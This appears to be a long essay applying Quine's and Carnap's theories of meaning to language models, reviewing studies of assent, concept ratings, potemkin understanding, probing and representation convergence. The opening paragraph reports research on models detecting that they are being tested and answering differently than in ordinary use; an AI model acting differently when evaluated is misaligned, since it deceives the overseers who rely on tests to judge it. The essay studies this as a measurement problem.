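A model may also detect that it is being tested and answer differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI measured such awareness in September 2025. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues (2026) on one model whose internal states distinguished tests from other text before it was trained as an assistant. The first stage of that training strengthened the distinction.

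A row of 200 animal pictures, each followed by "Wolf?", looks more like a test than something a user would send. This may not matter much for "wolf", because a model is unlikely to sort animals differently in a test. It matters more for "harm" or "honest", where training may have favoured cautious answers to anything that looks like a test. The model would then have one stimulus meaning for "harm" in tests and another in ordinary use, and the investigator would have measured the first instead of the second.

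An investigator can hide the question inside an ordinary task, such as sorting a user's holiday photographs, and compare the model's verdicts with those from the open test. A difference would be informative, but matching verdicts are weaker evidence because the model may have recognised the hidden question as a test too.

### Does assent need an intention?

Some philosophers would object that even a stable and unbiased "yes" from a model isn't assent, because it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions.

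Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally take "bat" to mean the equipment, which would make it true. Her intention therefore seems to settle which meaning the word has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something about the speaker must connect it to one of them. On their account, Sita doesn't need to make a conscious decision, as long as she has a concept of the animal and this concept explains why she said "bat".

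They argue that a language model has nothing comparable, because it converts the letters b-a-t into the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket, and learns only which pieces of text tend to follow which. The claim about the numbers is true only where the text enters the network. As Laubrock explains, the state at each position can draw on the states at earlier positions, so the numbers for "bat" can soon differ between "The cave was home to a bat" and "The cricketer picked up a bat". This removes one of their reasons for thinking that a model couldn't have an intention, though the difference may not itself amount to one.

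Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the idea that a model's words inherit their meaning from other speakers. Kripke himself thought that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that a model passes meaning on as a photocopier does. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If that community had produced text with the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would be identical to one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning.

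But people who meant different things by their words would normally write different things about the world. If the meanings changed in a coordinated way, as in the shuffle of Flora, Gus and Dot, the text could stay the same, but so could the people's own yeses and noes. The example shows that text doesn't fix reference, but neither does anything else people are disposed to say.

If models' outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers supply an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal", the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. On their view, neither "Yes" nor "bat" has any meaning of its own in the chatbot's answer.

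A behaviourist can reply that the test only requires the right pattern of behaviour. Quine's linguist treats "Evet" as assent without discovering an intention behind it. He relies on the fact that people say it when he repeats their own remarks back to them, and that when he asks "Gavagai?" they say it if a rabbit is present but not if a goat has replaced it. If a model's "yes" behaves in the same way, it is assent in the sense that the test uses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree and still call it ersatz assent. Someone who relies on the model to tell wolves from dogs needs to know when it will say yes, and can find this out without settling whether the assent is genuine.

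This reply is good enough for the test, but it defines assent so loosely that the snow classifier's label "Wolf" would also count. It also understates how much the linguist relies on intentions. He can set aside the hunter's no to "Gavagai?", for example, because he can guess what the hunter is trying to do. An investigator usually has less idea why a model gave an unexpected answer, and so has less justification for setting it aside.

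### What the remedies leave open

Quine suggested using reaction time to measure how doubtful a speaker's verdict is. For a language model, an investigator can look at the probabilities of the two answers and calculate

log [P(yes) / P(no)]

which is 0 when they are equally likely and rises as the model leans towards yes. This can reveal distinctions that the answers conceal. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text that Laubrock tested with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, but its probabilities still varied from text to text.

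The probabilities sometimes varied in the wrong direction. For newspaper articles, the trained version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.30 in the chat format, meaning it favoured "AI" more for human-written articles than for AI-written ones. Probabilities can therefore correct for a constant bias without making the model's use of a word match people's. They are also less useful when the model would probably have given neither answer, and developers don't always release them.

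Asking the question in several ways and averaging the results reduces the influence of any one wording. Laubrock tried three prompts, and the average effect of training as an assistant was similar for each. But only 8 of his 18 comparisons between an original network and its trained version showed a decline with all three prompts, so a single comparison can easily be misleading. Averaging can't remove a bias that every wording shares.

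Another option is to show the model labelled examples. Laubrock tested this on chat messages with 16 examples, and d′ rose reliably in 8 of the 11 cases. This suggests that the models could partly tell the texts apart but had attached the labels to the wrong features. But the examples teach the model how to use the labels, so its later answers don't show how it used them before.

An investigator can also avoid yes and no by showing the model two pictures and asking it to select the wolf. The model can't select both, so a bias towards yes has no effect. The order of the pictures may still affect its choice, as the order of the responses sometimes did for GPT-4.1, so the investigator should repeat each trial with the pictures swapped.

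An investigator could also let the model act, for example by controlling a gate that should admit sheepdogs and keep out wolves. This is closer to what people care about, but the model's actions depend on its goals as well as its concepts. If the gate stays shut when a husky arrives, the model may have taken the dog for a wolf, or it may have been unsure and put the safety of the sheep first. The investigator could ask the model which explanation is right, but would then be relying on its answers again.

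## What do comparisons of human and model word use find?

Most experiments that compare how people and models use words ask for ratings, the odd one out of three things, or whatever a word brings to mind, rather than a yes or no. This avoids having to decide what a model's "yes" expresses, but it means the experiments don't exactly measure stimulus meaning.

Early experiments tested how much text alone can teach a model about the senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* gives the reasoning behind them, which is that if nobody can find a difference between the concepts of a text-only model and those of a system connected to the world, there is little basis for claiming that the connection matters. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models rated how similar two sensations were. Like people, GPT-3 judged musical notes less similar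 the further apart they were, but more similar again at an octave. GPT-4's ratings of colours and consonants also reproduced patterns in people's ratings. These results are striking for models that had never heard a sound, although many books explain that notes an octave apart sound alike. The models were given only the names of the sensations, so they never had to recognise one.

### How much of a flower is its smell?

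Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made the same kind of comparison for about 4,442 words. They used two existing sets of human ratings. The first, from 829 people, covers seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easily people can picture what it stands for. The second, from 3,500 people, covers how much people experience a thing through each of six senses and through the actions of five parts of the body. For example, a rater might rate how much she experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving her torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini each rated the words four times.

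The researchers compared each model with individual people, and the people with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no good evidence that a model differed from people more than people differed from each other.

| | Emotion, imagery and similar (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
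| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 came closer than the counts suggest. Its largest shortfall, for hearing, was 1.1 standard deviations, and its shortfalls for smell and for the legs, mouth and torso were all below 0.4. Gemini's shortfalls were at least 3.8 for every sense except sight.

The comparison applies Rane and colleagues' standard for sharing a concept, which is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.36 because each person has some peculiar opinions. Each person's ratings then correlate at √0.36, or 0.6, with the average of a large group. A model that also correlates at 0.6 with the average will correlate with each person at about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it meets the standard. But it accounts for only 36% of the variation in the average ratings, so a model's correlation with the average matters too. In the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation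 Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average ratings at 0.58 for the feet and legs, 0.76 for sight and over 0.90 for pleasantness.

Nobody showed the models a flower, so the experiment resembles the part of Carnap's that used descriptions. Here "flower" is a very short description, and "exciting" is the word under test. The question also differed from Quine's, because in the printed prompt the model rates how arousing "human beings think" each word is. An anthropologist could give such ratings for people whose concepts she doesn't share. Good ratings show that a model can predict what people would say about a flower, but it might still use "exciting" differently when it isn't predicting people's answers.

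GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over their text-only counterparts on features closely tied to sight. The strength of a feature's tie to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Training on images probably helped, but the companies also made other, undisclosed changes between these models. Images may not be the only way to improve model ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu and colleagues, who trained models further on some of the human sensory ratings and found that the models' ratings improved substantially. This further training gave the models no sensory input, but it may have taught them how people use the rating scale or something new about the words.

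### The odd one out

Quine thought that people's verdicts agree because they share standards of similarity. Psychologists can test those standards by presenting three things and asking which is the odd one out. Given a wolf on grass, a wolf in snow and a snowplough in snow, most people would pick the snowplough, while a system that groups things by whether snow is present would pick the wolf on grass.

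In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such judgements from models about 1,854 objects, a small sample of the roughly one billion possible triplets. They used the judgements to give each object 66 numbers, chosen so that objects the models kept together had similar numbers. The objects clustered much as they do for people, and the researchers could interpret what the 66 numbers stood for. They conclude that the models' concepts of objects are fundamentally similar to people's, though not identical.

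Perfect agreement is impossible in this task because people disagree among themselves. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes 1.46 million judgements by 5,301 people about the same kinds of object. Even the best possible predictor would match only 67% of these choices, while guessing would match 33%. That puts the ceiling for kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, at about 0.51. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports that GPT-4o and people agreed on 47% of triplets of materials, a kappa of about 0.2. This is much lower than the ceiling for objects, but people may also agree less about materials.

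A good match in this task is evidence that two speakers would find the same things similar, but not that they use a word the same way. If the things are pictures, a model that swapped the words "wolf" and "husky" would still pass, because it never has to name them. The task also doesn't show where a word stops applying. A person and a model might agree that a wolf is more like a husky than like a cat, but disagree about whether a wolf-dog cross counts as a wolf.

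A model may also judge similarity by different standards depending on the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used more than one task to estimate the relations among 30 things. In one, people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. A map based on most of their choices predicted the rest with 75% accuracy, which is also how often people agreed with each other. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarises this research as finding that people's conceptual structure was much the same across cultures, while models' varied from task to task.

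### Is a penguin a good bird?

A speaker who knows which things are birds usually also knows that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with people on both category membership and typicality. The human data come from three classic studies of the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted categories such as furniture, fruit and clothing. They rated an orange as a very good example of a fruit, for instance, and a squash as a poor one.

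Shani and colleagues examined the list of numbers that a model uses for each word, without asking the model any questions. They used a standard program to sort the words into as many groups as people use, based on these numbers. They then scored how well the groups matched people's categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at whichever layer of the network did best. To test typicality, the researchers measured how close the numbers for a word such as "robin" were to those for its category, "bird". These distances hardly matched people's typicality ratings, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. BERT, a much smaller and older model, did better than most on both measures, with 0.60 for the groups and 0.38 for typicality.

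These results suggest that models absorb roughly which things belong together but not which are the best examples. They are weak evidence about word use, because Quine's linguist wants to know what the speaker would say about a penguin. The typicality figures above come from the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent a word before the network processes it. The model might well still answer that a penguin is an unusual bird. The simplest way to find out is to ask it, which would also allow tests of models such as GPT-5, whose internal numbers the researchers couldn't get.

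Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their categories more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance as a result. However, their measure of efficiency gives better scores to tight groups, and the program that formed the models' groups works by making them tight. This gives the models an advantage, because people's categories were not formed that way.

### What comes to mind

The most thorough comparison that includes models from 2026 is *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), which covers abstract words. The researchers asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns such as "justice", as an earlier study had asked people. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: things one senses or does, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations between words. For "art", "painting"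 would be the first kind, "awe" the second and "creativity" the fourth. The researchers then checked whether the words for which people often named feelings were also the ones for which the model did.

No model's answers had a correlation with people's above about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all gave far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer feelings. Larger models were no better. In a second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, the best model reached 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. When the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the correlations hardly changed.

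The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. The figures of 0.97 and 0.91 are for group averages, and one person who lists four things for "justice" would match the average much less closely. The words in the first experiment were also originally German, while the models received English translations. Still, models from several companies resembled each other far more than they resembled people, so their answers are not just noisy versions of human ones.

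The same 21 models did much better at rating. They scored how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 things, including colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, where the limit was about 0.89. Larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover a word's emotional side when asked about it, but don't otherwise mention it as people do.

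Listing is further from Quine's test than rating is. It shows which parts of a speaker's conception come to mind first, and two people who would call exactly the same acts unjust might list quite different things for "justice". The assistant's training may also matter, since a chatbot asked for the properties of a single word may produce something like a dictionary entry. The low correlations are therefore poor evidence that models apply "justice" to the wrong acts. They do show that an investigator would get a misleading picture from a model's lists alone, which is why Quine's linguist has to ask questions instead of relying on what speakers volunteer.

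### Why a short test works for people

A teacher can usually tell whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by asking for a definition and a couple of examples. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why such a small sample is enough, and whether it would be enough for a model.

Their answer is that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A pupil may think that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. That pupil will define haikus incorrectly, make the same mistake in every haiku they write and reject correct ones. A good exam question only has to detect the misunderstandings that people actually have, not every possible one.

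The invented example below shows how a test can work for people and fail for a model. The last three columns give verdicts on whether a poem is a haiku.

| | Definition | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-8-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct understanding | right | yes | no | yes |
| Pupil who expects 5-8-5 | wrong | no | yes | no |
| Pupil who accepts any three lines | wrong | yes | yes | yes |
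| Model that goes by subject | right | yes | yes | no |

If people make only the mistakes that the two pupils make, asking for the definition is a perfect test of people, because anyone who defines the concept correctly understands it. The model also gives the correct definition, perhaps because its training text contained it many times, but it sorts poems by whether they are about nature.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An *interpretation* is a function f that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S for which

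if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

The definition is a keystone in the haiku example. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation is not f\*. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper argues that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models if the possible interpretations are the same for both.

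That condition is stricter than necessary. A model could make mistakes that no person makes, and the exam would still work as long as its questions caught them. But examiners writing for human pupils have no reason to include such questions. For example, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes models that judge "a person breathing" plausible and "a dentist breathing" implausible.

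Quine's linguist depends on a similarly limited range of likely meanings when he settles on "Rabbit" after a few questions.

### Defining and applying

To test whether models have potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they checked whether it could use the concept by asking it to say whether an example was an instance, produce an instance that met certain constraints, and alter an example so that it did or didn't qualify.

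The first of these tasks is the closest of all to Quine's, because the model sees a case and judges whether a word applies to it. The cases were all texts, including lines from recent poetry competitions, examples by economics students, and 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The table gives unscaled error rates. The paper doubles the rates for the first task so that guessing would score 1. Its headline figure of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

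| | Recognise | Produce | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

In the paper's best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme, because it output "soft" where the poem needed a rhyme for "out". It correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme when asked.

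Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept such as slant rhyme, and in a separate conversation judged whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30%. The rates were only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which both reason at length before they answer.

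DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself but still failed half of the alteration tasks, so a model can be consistent without being right. It may have produced only easy examples for itself, or consistently applied an interpretation that differed from the experts'. GPT-4o's contradictions are harder to fit into the paper's framework, which assumes that every model has some interpretation f. A model that gives both yes and no answers for the same example has no single f to compare with a person's.

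A further automated test used questions from a large collection of exam problems. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded slightly wrong answers that it had written on purpose. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve a wrong answer.

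### Would people do better?

The largest gap in the evidence is that no people took the test. The paper gives examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and "soft" and "out" is a convincing one. But it doesn't measure how often a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with experts about a Reddit post. Durstewitz and Buehler found that people's own definitions of everyday words are poor guides to how they apply them, so some of the models' 27.5% would surely appear in people too.

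A definition may also be too easy a keystone, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues raised this problem themselves and simulated a harder test, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly, and then checked whether it could answer ten more. The harder test improved the results only modestly. But the model had to get all ten right, which a model that is right 90% of the time would do only about 35% of the time.

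Other errors look like slips. In one case from the automatic test, Claude 3.5 was right about what second cousins are. It wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then did not accept its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is lose count of the generations. The same slip by a model is a reason to check its working, but only weak evidence that it means something else by "cousin".

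*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to calling the models' understanding an illusion. In people, the ability to explain something and the ability to do it usually go together, so either is good evidence of the other. A model may have both abilities without connecting them. We can't tell from GPT-4o's failure with the poem whether it lacked the means to find a rhyme, had them but didn't use them, used them badly, or found a rhyme and then overrode it. This is a fair point about what is going on inside GPT-4o, but it makes little difference to someone who only wants to know what the model will accept as a rhyme, because a correct explanation predicts that poorly on either view.

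As in other yes-or-no tests, a bias towards one answer complicates the results here. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) had six models judge whether definitions of technical terms were correct. They were much better at spotting faulty definitions than at accepting good ones. The paper attributes this to a superficial grasp of how the terms are connected. That may be right, but a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the definition would produce the same pattern.

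The January 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* goes further than Mancoridis and colleagues. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, including animals, infants and people with brain injuries. The dentist and the failed rhyme fit that description, but establishing it would require giving the same tests to all those groups. The potemkin experiments didn't test even healthy adults.

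The argument from error patterns can rest on a weaker claim, that nobody yet knows the range of mistakes a model is likely to make. A short test is only as good as the examiner's knowledge of that range. Until someone has that knowledge, investigators have to use large random samples and search deliberately for disagreement. In the word-listing experiments, models from different companies differed from people in similar ways, so their mistakes may follow patterns of their own, and examiners could eventually learn to write questions that catch them.

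### Which words come closest?

People and models agree most about how pleasant a word is and about familiar kinds of object. Even GPT-3.5's judgements of pleasantness were about as close to individual people's as those people's were to each other. The odd-one-out results for objects agree with the picture tests, in which models recognised most hydrants.

Agreement is worse for words about bodily experience, at least in the models Xu and colleagues tested, which are all now old. It is also poor for some very simple visual words. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (February 2026) reported on eye-clinic tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines, even though "The left line is longer" is about as good an observation sentence as one could find.

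Quine expected people to agree most closely where a look is enough to settle the answer, as with "Red". Models partly reverse this pattern, doing well when a lot of text bears on the answer and badly when the answer depends on looking. This makes sense if most of their information is collateral. An investigator therefore can't start with the simplest words and assume that a model that passes tests of "kitchen" can be trusted with "longer".

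Technical terms such as "sunk cost fallacy" fall in between. The models in the potemkin study could nearly always define these terms but applied them correctly to about three examples in four. Newer models may do better, and only a comparison with people would show how much of the remaining error matters.

Abstract words like "justice" are the hardest to generalize about. The best correlation between a model and people is 0.37 when the model lists and 0.76 when it rates, although the two tasks used different sets of words. We can't tell from either figure which acts the model would call unjust. Finding out would require describing the same acts to people and to a current model, asking both "Is this unjust?", and letting them answer "can't tell".

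## Can a model's internal states settle what its words mean?

One way to find out what a model would call unjust is to describe more and more acts to it. Another is structure analysis, which means looking inside the model. Carnap judged structure analysis more powerful because it can give a general answer and, in favourable cases, a complete one (p. 44). Quine, by contrast, holds that looking into a speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because he is studying usage that speakers share (*Word and Object*, p. 31).

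At the time the disagreement was theoretical, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it.

### A blueprint without a designer

Training sets a network's *weights*, which then stay the same. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes from the weights for a particular input. An investigator who has the weights can calculate exactly how likely a model is to say yes to a picture of a husky. But the model performs the same calculation when it answers, so the investigator learns no more than from a single trial. Carnap's investigator wanted a general condition, F₁, under which the robot would say yes. An engineer might give a robot a part for detecting horns, but nobody decided what each of a language model's billions of weights should do. The investigator therefore has to look for a short description of what the weights do together, and there may not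 be one.

Networks also illustrate Quine's point about private wiring. Suppose one layer of a network holds two numbers, 3 for how rabbit-like a picture is and 1 for how snowy it is. A second network holds their sum and difference instead, 4 and 2, and its next layer recovers 3 and 1 from them. The two networks always give the same answers, although their numbers at that layer differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) states the general rule. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix M doesn't change the function the network computes, provided the later layers undo the multiplication with M⁻¹.

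Quine would rightly say that these two networks use their words in the same way. But an investigator still has reason to examine the wiring, because a machine may not share people's sense of similarity. Knowing whether the rabbit number or the snow number determines the answer would let the investigator predict how the machine will respond.

### Probing

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. To find out whether a model registers snow, an investigator would:

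1. collect pictures with snow and pictures without it;
2. run the model on each picture and record the activations at one layer;
3. train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart;
4. test the probe on new pictures.

If the probe does well, the activations carry information about snow. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a well-known example in a draft paper, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could use probes to read the state of the board from its activations, for example whether there was a black tile on the square e4.

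A newer method gives every word in a model's vocabulary something like a probe of its own, without labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. They calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

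J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, and h_final is the vector at the last layer. Another matrix, W, turns h_final into a score for each word. The row of W · J for "spider" is the lens vector for "spider". The more strongly the activations point in its direction, the more they dispose the model, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages in languages that the text never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the lens's top words in all four tasks. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared about equally often in each task. Someone who saw only this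 result might conclude that the model relied on "Spanish" in all four.

### Changing an activation

To find out whether the model does rely on it, the investigator can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues swap one word's lens vector for another's:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two lens vectors, c is the amount of each in the activations, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the activations contain 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French", they contain 0.5 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French" after the swap, and the rest of the activations stays the same.

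After this swap, the model identified the Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. A probe alone could have read "Spanish" in all four tasks, but it would not have shown that changing it affected only two of them.

Swaps can also change a step that the model never puts into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in its internal states, it answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers did, so the model seems to have identified the animal first and then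 the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector already contained some "8", in which case the swap might have changed the answer directly.

The experiment closest to a test of a concept replaced the model's internal state for "France" with its state for "China" in several sentences. The same change made the model give China's capital, language and continent. This is good evidence that one internal state plays much of the role that a concept should, because several inferences depend on it. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may fail to find its states for them.

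Gurnee and colleagues then tested how much of the information in an ordinary probe affects the answer. They made a probe for an unspoken step, such as "China", by averaging the activations from questions that implied it and subtracting the average for all such steps. They split the probe into a part built from 25 lens vectors, which accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens-vector part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they stopped it from acting through the lens vectors. Most of the probe's variance therefore had little to do with the answer, at least in this kind of question.

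### Comparing two systems

Neither method shows directly whether two systems organise their concepts alike. To investigate that, one can compare which things each system treats as similar. Comparing the systems' numbers one by one is useless, as the example of 3 and 1 shows.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this idea to argue for the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from text or pictures. The evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both, and counted the overlap:

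score = (neighbours in common) / 10

If a picture of a wolf and its caption have three neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. More capable language models had higher average scores, which suggested that a model trained only on text might eventually organise the world in the same way as a system that can see.

The scores were still low, and they depend on how many items are searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, or fewer than one and a half shared neighbours out of ten. When they searched 15 million items instead, the score fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means the two lists hardly overlapped. In a small collection, any car may be the nearest neighbour of any other car. Among millions of items, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's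 is a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, continued to agree as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise their contents differently.

Other tests also weaken the original claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that similarity scores can rise simply because networks are larger. After they corrected for this, models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on another common similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so some similarity comes from the networks' shared design.

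By contrast, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that newer language models continue the upward trend if the captions are clean and informative. They agree that a vision model and a language model are still much less alike than two vision models or two language models. The hypothesis may therefore be right about the direction of the trend but far from true of current systems.

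Murphy and Brostow combined comparison with intervention. They used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best aligns one model's lens vectors with another's. They then took the difference between the lens vectors for "elephant" and "dog", neither of which was used for the fit, from a model trained only on text. They rotated this difference and added it to the internal representation of one half of a picture of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model. Qwen3-VL's output then described an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. The intervention succeeded in 92% of tests with 12 kinds of object and four language models, one of them multimodal. Rotations fitted to scrambled word pairs never succeeded.

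Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures together with text, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on image classifiers trained without any text. The effect remained but was less than a quarter as strong as that of the classifier's own vector, and two-thirds of it also appeared for related classes. This fits Koepke's account of shared broad categories. A language model's vector for "wolf" would probably separate wolves from kitchens better than it would separate wolves from huskies.

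Rane and colleagues also warn that a match in geometry doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts as people do.

### Looking for "part" and "undetached"

Armstrong has suggested a way to apply internal evidence to "gavagai". The speaker may have one internal variable for "part of an animal" and another for "undetached", and an investigator could check whether these are active along with the word.

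For a multimodal model, the test might go like this:

1. Train one probe to distinguish parts from whole things, and another to distinguish attached parts from loose ones, such as the handle on a cup from a handle on the floor.
2. Ask the model whether a rabbit's ear is still attached, to make sure that both probes respond when they should.
3. Show the model a rabbit, ask "Rabbit?", and read the probes again.
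4. Suppress both variables and repeat the question.

If the model answers yes by combining "rabbit", "part" and "undetached", both probes should respond at step 3, and a yes should become less likely at step 4. Step 4 is needed because a variable can be active without affecting the answer, as "Spanish" was. The Jacobian lens would be awkward here because it covers only words that the model treats as a single piece of text. "Part" is probably one of these, but "undetached" probably isn't.

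If the two variables were inactive, that would count against one way of meaning "undetached rabbit part", but not all of them. People can use "orphan" without first thinking of parents and then of death. A speaker whose simplest animal words applied to undetached parts might likewise have a single state for them. Activity in both variables would also be inconclusive, because a model that sees a rabbit may represent its ears whatever "rabbit" means.

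The test is more useful with a rival interpretation such as "snow". If a variable for snow is active whenever the model outputs "Wolf", and suppressing it changes the answer, then the answer depends on snow, and the model may label a husky in snow as a wolf.

### Who interprets the variables?

The investigator calls a variable "part" because the probe responded to ears and handles. But whenever there is an ear, there is also a stage of an ear, so the variable, like "gavagai", could stand for either. The lens has a similar limitation. It finds the internal state that disposes a model to say "rabbit", but this doesn't settle what the word applies to.

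The shuffle of Flora, Gus and Dot shows that the difficulty is general. Suppose we reinterpret the model's internal states along with its words, so that its state for Flora now stands for Gus, and so on. The two networks gave the same answers with different numbers, but this reinterpretation leaves even the numbers unchanged. So nothing an investigator could read in the network would count against it.

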